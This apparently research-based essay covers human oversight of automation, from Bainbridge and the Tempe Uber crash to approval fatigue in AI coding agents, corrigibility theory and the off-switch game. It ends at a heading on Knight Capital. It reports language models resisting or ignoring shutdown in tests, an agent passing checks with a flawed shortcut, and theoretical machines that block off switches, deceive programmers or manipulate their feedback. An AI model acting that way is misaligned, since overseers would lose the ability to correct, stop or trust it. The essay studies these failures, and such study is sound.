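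Two of the jobs left to the operator are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Engineers installed the system because it controls the process better than the operator does, yet they expect the operator to check its work. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more measurements into account, so nobody can check each of its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and that judgment is a weak basis for overruling the computer if engineers installed it because human judgment wasn't good enough for the task.

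Taking over is also harder than the manual job used to be, because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that operators who take over should be more skilled and less busy than average. Instead, they are busier because of the fault, and automation has left them less skilled.

### What long watching does to a supervisor

The first problem is staying attentive when little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments by N. H. Mackworth, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could watch effectively for rare signals for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals so that they would look at the instruments, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

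A wide-awake operator may also stop checking because he trusts the machine. If a controller fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator who skips every check for an hour will miss no failure about 999 times in 1,000. Each quiet hour makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Safety investigators call this automation complacency. Unlike tiredness, it does not improve with a rest break.

An operator who notices a fault may still lack what researchers call situation awareness, the knowledge of what state the process is in. People who control a plant by hand keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made, and these take time to build up. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation and must act on very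 little information.

The control loop can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the earlier thermostat example, an open window cooled the room by only 1 degree, while the heating doubled from 9 degrees to 18. A person watching the thermometer would have seen almost no change until the heating reached its limit and the temperature fell quickly. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system also monitor unusual movements in the variables it controls. Here, a display of the heating output would have revealed the open window much sooner.

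Finally, skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. The ability to judge how strongly and when to act deteriorates most, so experts who have spent years monitoring may control the process like beginners. They wait to see the effect of each action before taking the next, which adds delay. If a reading then looks odd, they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own last correction caused it. They also find it harder to recall knowledge of the process that they rarely need. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

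These weaknesses need different remedies. A loud alarm can make up for poor attention, but it does not show an operator what the plant has been doing for the past half hour or restore his skill at the controls.

### A quick take-over and a good one

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written partly in response to European rules that require human oversight, lists three aims of such oversight in order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, in which the person must recognize a bad output and decide whether to override it. The third, which the paper calls synergy, requires the person to correct the system's errors and leave its good decisions unchanged, so that the two together may do better than either would alone.

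Timing how fast somebody grabs the controls measures only the beginning of a handover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formula for the chance of failure also includes mistakes people make when they have enough time. Suppose one operator acts immediately. He runs out of time in 5% of emergencies and makes a mistake in 40% of the rest. Another operator checks the instruments first, runs out of time in 20% of emergencies, and makes a mistake in 10% of the rest. The fast operator fails in 43% of emergencies and the slower one in 28%.

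An operator who takes over promptly can still make things worse by correcting too strongly. If he has lost the feel for the process, his reaction delay can turn those corrections into growing swings. Correcting too weakly can be just as bad. The Ethiopian Airlines captain, for example, responded promptly to the automatic trim, but his first correction was only partial.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

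On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, and to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. These rules let her act almost instantly, but they could not help her detect a hazard.

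The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which combines the car's data with video of the operator.

| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle that is not in the car's path | Still looking down |
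| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Changes the label repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
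| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | Off | Brakes |

The system detected the woman early but did not correctly predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it gave her a new label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary when she was walking into the car's path.

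Uber had introduced the 1-second braking delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to let the system verify the hazard or the operator take control, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its rules allowed only if that could still prevent a collision. The rules limited both the braking force and how quickly it could build up, so full braking took 1.4 s to reach. The system detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact, so it could not have stopped the car in time under its own rules even without the delay.

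A person could brake harder. Tempe police found that the car could slow by about 9 m/s every second, so it needed a little over 20 m to stop. At the speeds the car recorded, full braking had to begin about 1.1 s before impact to stop it before it reached the woman. The operator looked up about a tenth of a second after that. Braking instantly would have reduced the force of the collision and might have given the woman time to get clear, but it could not have stopped the car short of her.

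With the 1.5 s reaction time from the earlier example of the car and the wall, the operator would have had to notice the woman about 2.6 s before impact. She becomes visible in the car's video only about 2 s before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much farther than the video shows. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

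The operator could take over promptly when she knew she had to. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. That alert did not warn of an imminent collision, so she might have responded faster to one that did. But in the crash itself, the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Her last glance at the console was one of many. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking toward the bottom of the console, where she had placed her phone. She looked there 23 times in the almost 3 minutes before the crash. Her longest glance, about 23 minutes before the crash on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds without incident. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

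The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and listed Uber's failure to counter that complacency among the contributing causes. Her choice to look away and a job that made that choice likely can both be to blame.

The car had left the factory with equipment that might have prevented the death. Uber's system switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes whenever it was driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The warning would have sounded 2.5 s before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 s before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit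 her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real equipment might have done less well, but the automatic brakes would have worked even if the operator never looked up. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during automated driving.

### Approving an AI agent's actions unread

The Tempe operator was on the loop, and the car did not wait for her to act. An AI coding agent can instead pause for approval before running each command, which puts its user in the loop with as much time as they want to decide. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026.

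Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in 100 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

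Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. At that later rate, a second reviewer who was equally tired and worked independently would raise the share caught only to about 10%. Lack of time cannot explain the misses, because the agent waited for the testers to answer. The requests, like the log that plant operators had to keep, required a response that people could give without taking in what was on the screen.

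The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of the approval requests with an automatic check, so an independent experiment would be stronger evidence. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

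Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, perhaps because there are fewer of them and each one matters more. It doesn't show that people catch 39% of bad plans, since a user who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different approach.

#### Do experienced users watch more closely?

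Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of the same product, found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

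Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, and found that about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who stops an agent for being slow may not have read any of its commands.

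Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch easily. But the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, well beyond the half hour in Mackworth's experiments. People also supervise less when the work is harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

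However, late correction is often still possible. Of nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled from these customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Wiener assumed in his warning about fast machines that their actions cannot be undone, but most of these can. A reviewer could concentrate on the 8,000 or so that appeared irreversible, provided that something reliably identifies such actions beforehand.

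### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

An error can also survive careful review after the agent has finished. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They conclude that effective oversight has four components:

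- Knowledge: users understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: they can see and interpret its steps as well as its final output.
- Control: they can direct its work, for instance by limiting its tools or access to data.
- Intervention: they can pause, redirect, undo or stop the work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation request is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. But a pause button doesn't much help someone who can't tell when to press it, as Wiener had argued with his example of ataxia.

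In one task, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the results fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

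Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher first checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. This quick check can reveal that the agent has used the wrong data. But some programming languages count from 0 and others from 1, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this when moving between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot wouldn't reveal this mistake because the legs would still alternate, and the program would run without errors.

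Reading everything that an agent did would catch more of these errors, but it can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Their report recommends showing users the few signs that would reveal a serious failure, as the plot of the legs did for one kind of error. Somebody has to know which signs those are, and even a well-chosen sign can miss a fault, as happened with the shifted labels.

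The team reviewed the agents' work after each run rather than watching continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about stopping an agent in time. It also includes no error rates. Passi and Singh claim that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users become complacent. This is consistent with Bainbridge's work and the Tempe crash, but Passi and Singh's laboratory cases don't test it.

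### What keeps a supervisor ready

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions. With enough practice, operators can learn responses well enough to use them to gain time while they work out what has happened.

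Training works less well for unforeseen faults, because nobody can simulate them. Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies, and points out that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice on the job. A company that automates to save money on skilled staff may therefore save less than it expects.

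A display that shows each measurement beside its permitted range makes a fault easy to see, but only if the operator looks at it. Bainbridge also speculated that a display that is very easy to read might leave operators with a poorer understanding of the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it.

The experiments on sharing work between people and computers are more encouraging, though Bainbridge reports only the direction of their results, not the size. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot probably freed them to think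 about the fault. So automation doesn't always leave people less able to deal with a failure, and it may help most when they would otherwise be overloaded.

This suggests adjusting the computer's share to the person's workload. Chu and Rouse tested a system that took over some decisions when tasks began to queue up. Such a system has to make clear who is doing what, or the person and the computer may each leave a task to the other. But in another study by Ephrath, performance was worse with a computer's advice, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

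An automatic system can also ask for help before its supervisor notices a problem. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. This method works only if the system can detect that it is in difficulty, but there may be signs of difficulty even when it misinterprets its input. The Tempe car had changed its label for the woman it hit twice by 4.2 s before impact. If that had triggered an alert and the operator had again taken 3 seconds to respond, she would have taken control 1.2 s before impact, a tenth of a second before the last moment for full braking. An alert that sensitive would probably also have sounded many times on drives when nothing was wrong, and the operator might have learned to ignore it.

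## Whether the machine accepts a change of goal

Neither MCAS nor the Tempe car did anything to keep people from switching it off or taking over. People corrected these machines too late, and more time would have helped.

Writers on AI safety also worry that a machine may have a reason to keep its present goal and some means of doing so. Giving people more time to intervene doesn't remove this problem and can make it worse, because a machine that predicts a correction can use the delay to prevent it.

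### Why a machine might protect its goal

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, build on an argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect that goal. The argument has five premises:

1. The machine chooses its actions by predicting their results.
2. It ranks those results by its present goal.
3. Its predictions cover its own future behaviour, including what it would do with a different goal.
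4. With a different goal, it would serve the present one worse.
5. It has a way to make the change less likely, at a cost smaller than the loss it predicts.

Suppose the program running Wiener's bottle factory could forecast its own output. It predicts a million bottles next year under its present target, and 200,000 under the target the owner will set once he sees the accounts. His correction would reduce output by 800,000 bottles. If the program could delay the accounts with a loss of only 1,000 bottles, doing so would score higher under its present target than sending them on time. This requires no survival instinct, since protecting the target would be what Samuel called a subsidiary intention.

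The first, third and fifth premises don't hold for a thermostat, because it predicts nothing and can't stop anyone from turning its dial. Soares and colleagues agree that simple machines are easy to switch off, and expect trouble only when a machine can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or misleading its programmers.

Another version of the argument is that shutdown removes an agent's options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which an agent can either shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms, each of which leads to further choices. If somebody picked at random which of ten final states to reward, and only one of the ten was shutdown, the agent would do best to avoid shutdown nine times out of ten.

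But developers don't pick goals at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to a similar theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. On that assumption, learning not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't make an agent any less likely to steal an albino snake, because it never met one in training. Thorstad points out that today's models generalize better than that.

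Thorstad also objects that a machine may have several goals. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, that goal may outweigh whatever the machine would gain by resisting. The five premises therefore show that a machine has one reason to resist, but how strong that reason is compared with others depends on the machine's other goals. His criticism makes resistance seem less likely, but it doesn't provide a way to check those goals in advance.

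### Why paying a machine to stop fails

Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. Such a machine must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new systems it builds must also be corrigible.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small part of the problem of getting a machine to accept a change of goal. It considers a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should do its job unless someone presses the button, in which case it should shut down. It should have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and any machines it builds should obey the button too.

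An obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down. The table uses invented numbers to show why the size of the reward matters. The machine earns 100 if it finishes its work, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Blocking the button takes 5 off its total, and so does provoking the programmers into pressing it.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
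|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 95 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 150 | 125 | 95 | 145 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the machine does best to block the shutdown button. If the reward is too high, the machine does best to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only while the machine's prospects stay the same. If the machine won a lottery that made finishing worth 200, it would again do best to block the button, because blocking it would be worth 195 and leaving it alone 150.

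A technique by Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference keeps the reward in balance by recalculating it. Let N be the score for normal work and S the score for shutting down properly. A machine that shuts down receives

S + (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody does).

On average, this equals what the machine would have earned by continuing. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine shuts down when told to and won't give up any amount of N merely to change the chance of a press. But they find two faults.

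The machine has no reason to keep its own shutdown working. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction equipment, and making the equipment respond to the button would take an extra minute. Spending that minute would slightly reduce N. Leaving the feature out would greatly reduce S, but the formula compensates the machine for that loss. The machine therefore leaves the feature out, however much damage the equipment might do after a shutdown.

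The other fault appears when the machine can make pressing the button depend on luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches the toss. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected N if nobody presses is now 10, and the formula gives 10 after tails as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely. A machine that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people would press it.

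Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. The machine would still gain by finding a form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover, and its builders would be relying on it not to find one. Even defining shutdown is difficult. A machine putting up a building could endanger people by immediately letting go of its cranes, but if it has to dismantle its work first, part of it must keep running for hours or days. The paper ends without a solution.

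### Machines that learn to avoid interruption

The machine with the coin makes plans about its button, but a machine that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruption without planning, because interruptions lower its average reward.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than it gets for sorting, and the robot learns to stay in. The owner's efforts to protect it from the rain have taught it to neglect the more important job.

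Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus a discounted value for what comes next. For what comes next, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, even if a person has forced it.

In another example, a robot can earn 1 per step in a place where people sometimes interrupt it, or 0.9 per step where nobody does. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the two places are worth 2 and 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75. A robot using Sarsa learns to avoid the first place, while one using Q-learning still values it at 2 and keeps going there. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating its estimates with the action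 the robot would have chosen for itself.

These proofs concern the long run, and they require the robot to ignore some interruptions. Otherwise, a robot that people always interrupt in the same situation would never learn what happens if it continues. The share it ignores shrinks over time, but under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. Designers can choose a schedule with fewer failures, but any failure matters if the interruptions are for emergencies.

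Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has specified the reward correctly, and they leave open whether their approach works for methods that adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating values. Their robot acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. That removes a reason to resist interruption, but, like utility indifference, it gives the robot no reason to keep the button working.

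### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later examined how general the difficulty is. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when doing so hinders their other goals.

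According to the first theorem, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, and will cause the press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the agent has consistent preferences and cares about tampering only because of its results.

Thornley adds that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs. If it values each step 10% less than the one before, staying on is worth 10, and it would give up as much as 10 in reward to avoid shutdown. If it discounts by only 1%, staying on is worth 100. An agent has to be patient to work on long projects, so the more useful it is for them, the more it would give up to keep running.

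Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down tells an agent that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also prefer not to disobey them. This is a good reply if the agent cares about those wishes and believes the person is well informed. The theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, but developers still have to build one.

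Some researchers instead try to remove the preference for staying on. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. The agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button to get more time. They make good use of whatever time they have but choose at random whether to extend it. Thorstad objects that such an agent often gives up coins it could have collected, and that the loss has no upper limit, since a longer game can hold any number of coins.

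In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped control it would switch itself off instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine has a reason to frighten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this problem is less serious than it looks, partly because a machine that can shut itself down doesn't need people to do it.

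### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's choices are worth:

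- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a person who knows which case holds: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the person stops the action only when it is bad. In general, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is the smaller of the expected gain from good cases (here 6) and the expected loss from bad ones (here 8). Neither can be negative, so a robot never loses by deferring to somebody who always decides correctly. This reasoning would fail if lightning switched the robot off at random, because lightning carries no information about the action.

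In the original game, nothing is lost by waiting for the person. As an illustration, suppose that waiting reduces the value of deferring from 6 to 6 − c. Deferring is then worthwhile only while c is below 6. Above that, this robot would switch itself off, which is safe but useless. The table shows what happens if the robot is more confident that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring, before the cost of waiting | Highest c worth paying | If waiting costs more |
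|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | Acts without asking |

If each minute of waiting lowers the payoff by 0.1, deferring is worthwhile for these robots only if the wait is shorter than 60, 20 and 2 minutes, respectively. Human slowness therefore weakens the incentive to defer, so the first obstacle can lead to the second. The effect is greatest for confident robots, which are also the ones that act alone when the wait is long.

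Careless supervision also weakens the robot's incentive to defer. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the person in the first example approved every good action but refused bad ones at that rate, deferring would be worth about −0.9, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. At 90% confidence, deferring would still beat acting alone, but by less than 0.3.

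Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the robot and the person each have information the other lacks. Giving either side more information can then make the robot defer less, so better monitoring may not help.

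### A machine that is sure of its goal

The game's result depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the value learns nothing from the person's decision, and that it does better by not deferring if the person ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people with limited reasoning ability, where a robot without uncertainty disables its switch.

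One reply is that a machine's certainty about its goal would usually be an error, which designers can avoid by matching its confidence to its evidence. They can't simply add doubt to be safe, because too much would make the machine ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack some fact about the world that the person knows, which could give it a reason to defer.

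Neither reply covers a machine that can resolve its doubts another way. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, such a machine might disable its switch and learn what it needs to know before deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where a machine gets its information as well as on how uncertain it is. It also cites work by Smitha Milli and others showing that a machine with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. The person may well be pleased with the results but can no longer rely on the switch to stop the machine.

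Soares and colleagues had raised a harder objection, that a machine is uncertain only about what its designers left open. If they program it to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, it may study which drugs work best, and resist when its horrified programmers try to switch it off. The programmers' mistake is in the rule for learning the goal, which the machine treats as certain. Designers could make it uncertain about that rule too, but it would then need a further rule for resolving that uncertainty.

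### Goals that people keep correcting

Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch game, wants to change how developers specify goals in the first place. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and build a machine to achieve it. He thinks this is unworkable outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead:

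1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell notes that uncertainty makes no difference if the machine can never learn more, because it can then act on the average. In the off-switch example, the average is −2, so a robot that couldn't consult anyone would simply treat the action as bad. The uncertainty matters because people supply new evidence while the machine is running. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats an instruction to shut down as part of this exchange, which makes the shutdown problem a special case of Russell's model.

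When a machine uses people's reactions to keep updating its estimate of what they want, goal-setting becomes a control loop. The reactions are the measurement, and the estimate is the set-point. People don't have to get the goal right at the start, just as a driver doesn't have to plan every turn of the wheel before leaving home.

As in any other loop, the feedback has to arrive in time. The people giving it also have to know what they want.

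The machine must also treat its estimate as provisional. If it simply maximizes the current estimate, it is in the same position as the bottle program. It may do best by that estimate if it stops the updates or influences the people who supply them. Russell argues that algorithms which choose social media posts to maximize clicks learn to make users more predictable. The users' clicks still reach the algorithm, but they become a poorer guide to what the users wanted before the algorithm influenced them.

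### Tests on language models

Tests in 2025 and 2026 show that some language models do not always stop when told to, but researchers disagree about why. Thorstad reports a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models, so much of it may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority. Thorstad adds that the study used a single task in which carrying on did no harm.

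*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce confusion about who was asking by giving models a way to verify that a request was genuine. Its 63,000 tests on seven models inserted requests to stop into records of coding work. Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting, and the highest rate for any one model in a single setting was 11.7%. Some carried on even after verifying the request, and said they had work to finish. Their statements don't establish the cause, but confusion about who was asking can't explain these cases.

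When the models had no means to verify requests, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 47.5% of tests in the same setting, the highest rate of any model tested. Some of this caution is useful, because an attacker can also send a request to stop. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake requests in files that the models read, Qwen ignored all 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro had ignored only 4% of the genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones.

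## Four failures of fast systems, timed stage by stage

The command to stop always arrived in the tests on language models, but in real failures it often comes late or goes to the wrong part of the system. Investigators have reconstructed some of these failures in enough detail to time six moments, which don't always come in this order: the start of the fault, its first signal, when somebody noticed it, the correct diagnosis, the first action that worked, and the end of the harm.

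### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings, the final version of which appeared on 30 September 2010.

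According to the final findings, the trouble began when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) noted in *Crash Cart* that the contracts were worth over $4 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

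From 2:41 pm the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. It then fell by another 1.7% in 15 seconds, about nine times as fast. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

| Moment | 6 May 2010, US Eastern time |
|---|---|
| Start of fault | 2:32 pm: the selling program starts |
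| First signal | About 2:41 pm: the price begins to fall steeply |
| Human detection | Within minutes, by many traders separately |
| Correct diagnosis | 30 September 2010, and still incomplete |
| Effective action | 2:45:28 pm: the automatic five-second pause |
| End of harm | About 3:00 pm: most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The pause worked without removing the cause of the fall, and nearly five months before anybody published a full explanation. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, an article on the preliminary findings, mentions a firm that did nothing but sell from 2:32 to 2:51 pm, so selling continued for more than five minutes after the pause while the price rose. The market had lacked buyers, and five seconds gave some of them time to come back, though it was too short for a person to find out why the price had fallen.

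The pause also covered only one market. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy individual shares had set their systems to stop after a sudden price change so that someone could check the data for errors. That precaution is sensible for one firm, but so many systems stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Some traders carried on by hand but couldn't keep up with the volume. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which undid this part of the harm.

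Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit", and more possible causes have emerged since. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. The exchange would have waited years if it had needed a correct diagnosis before stopping trading.

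### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

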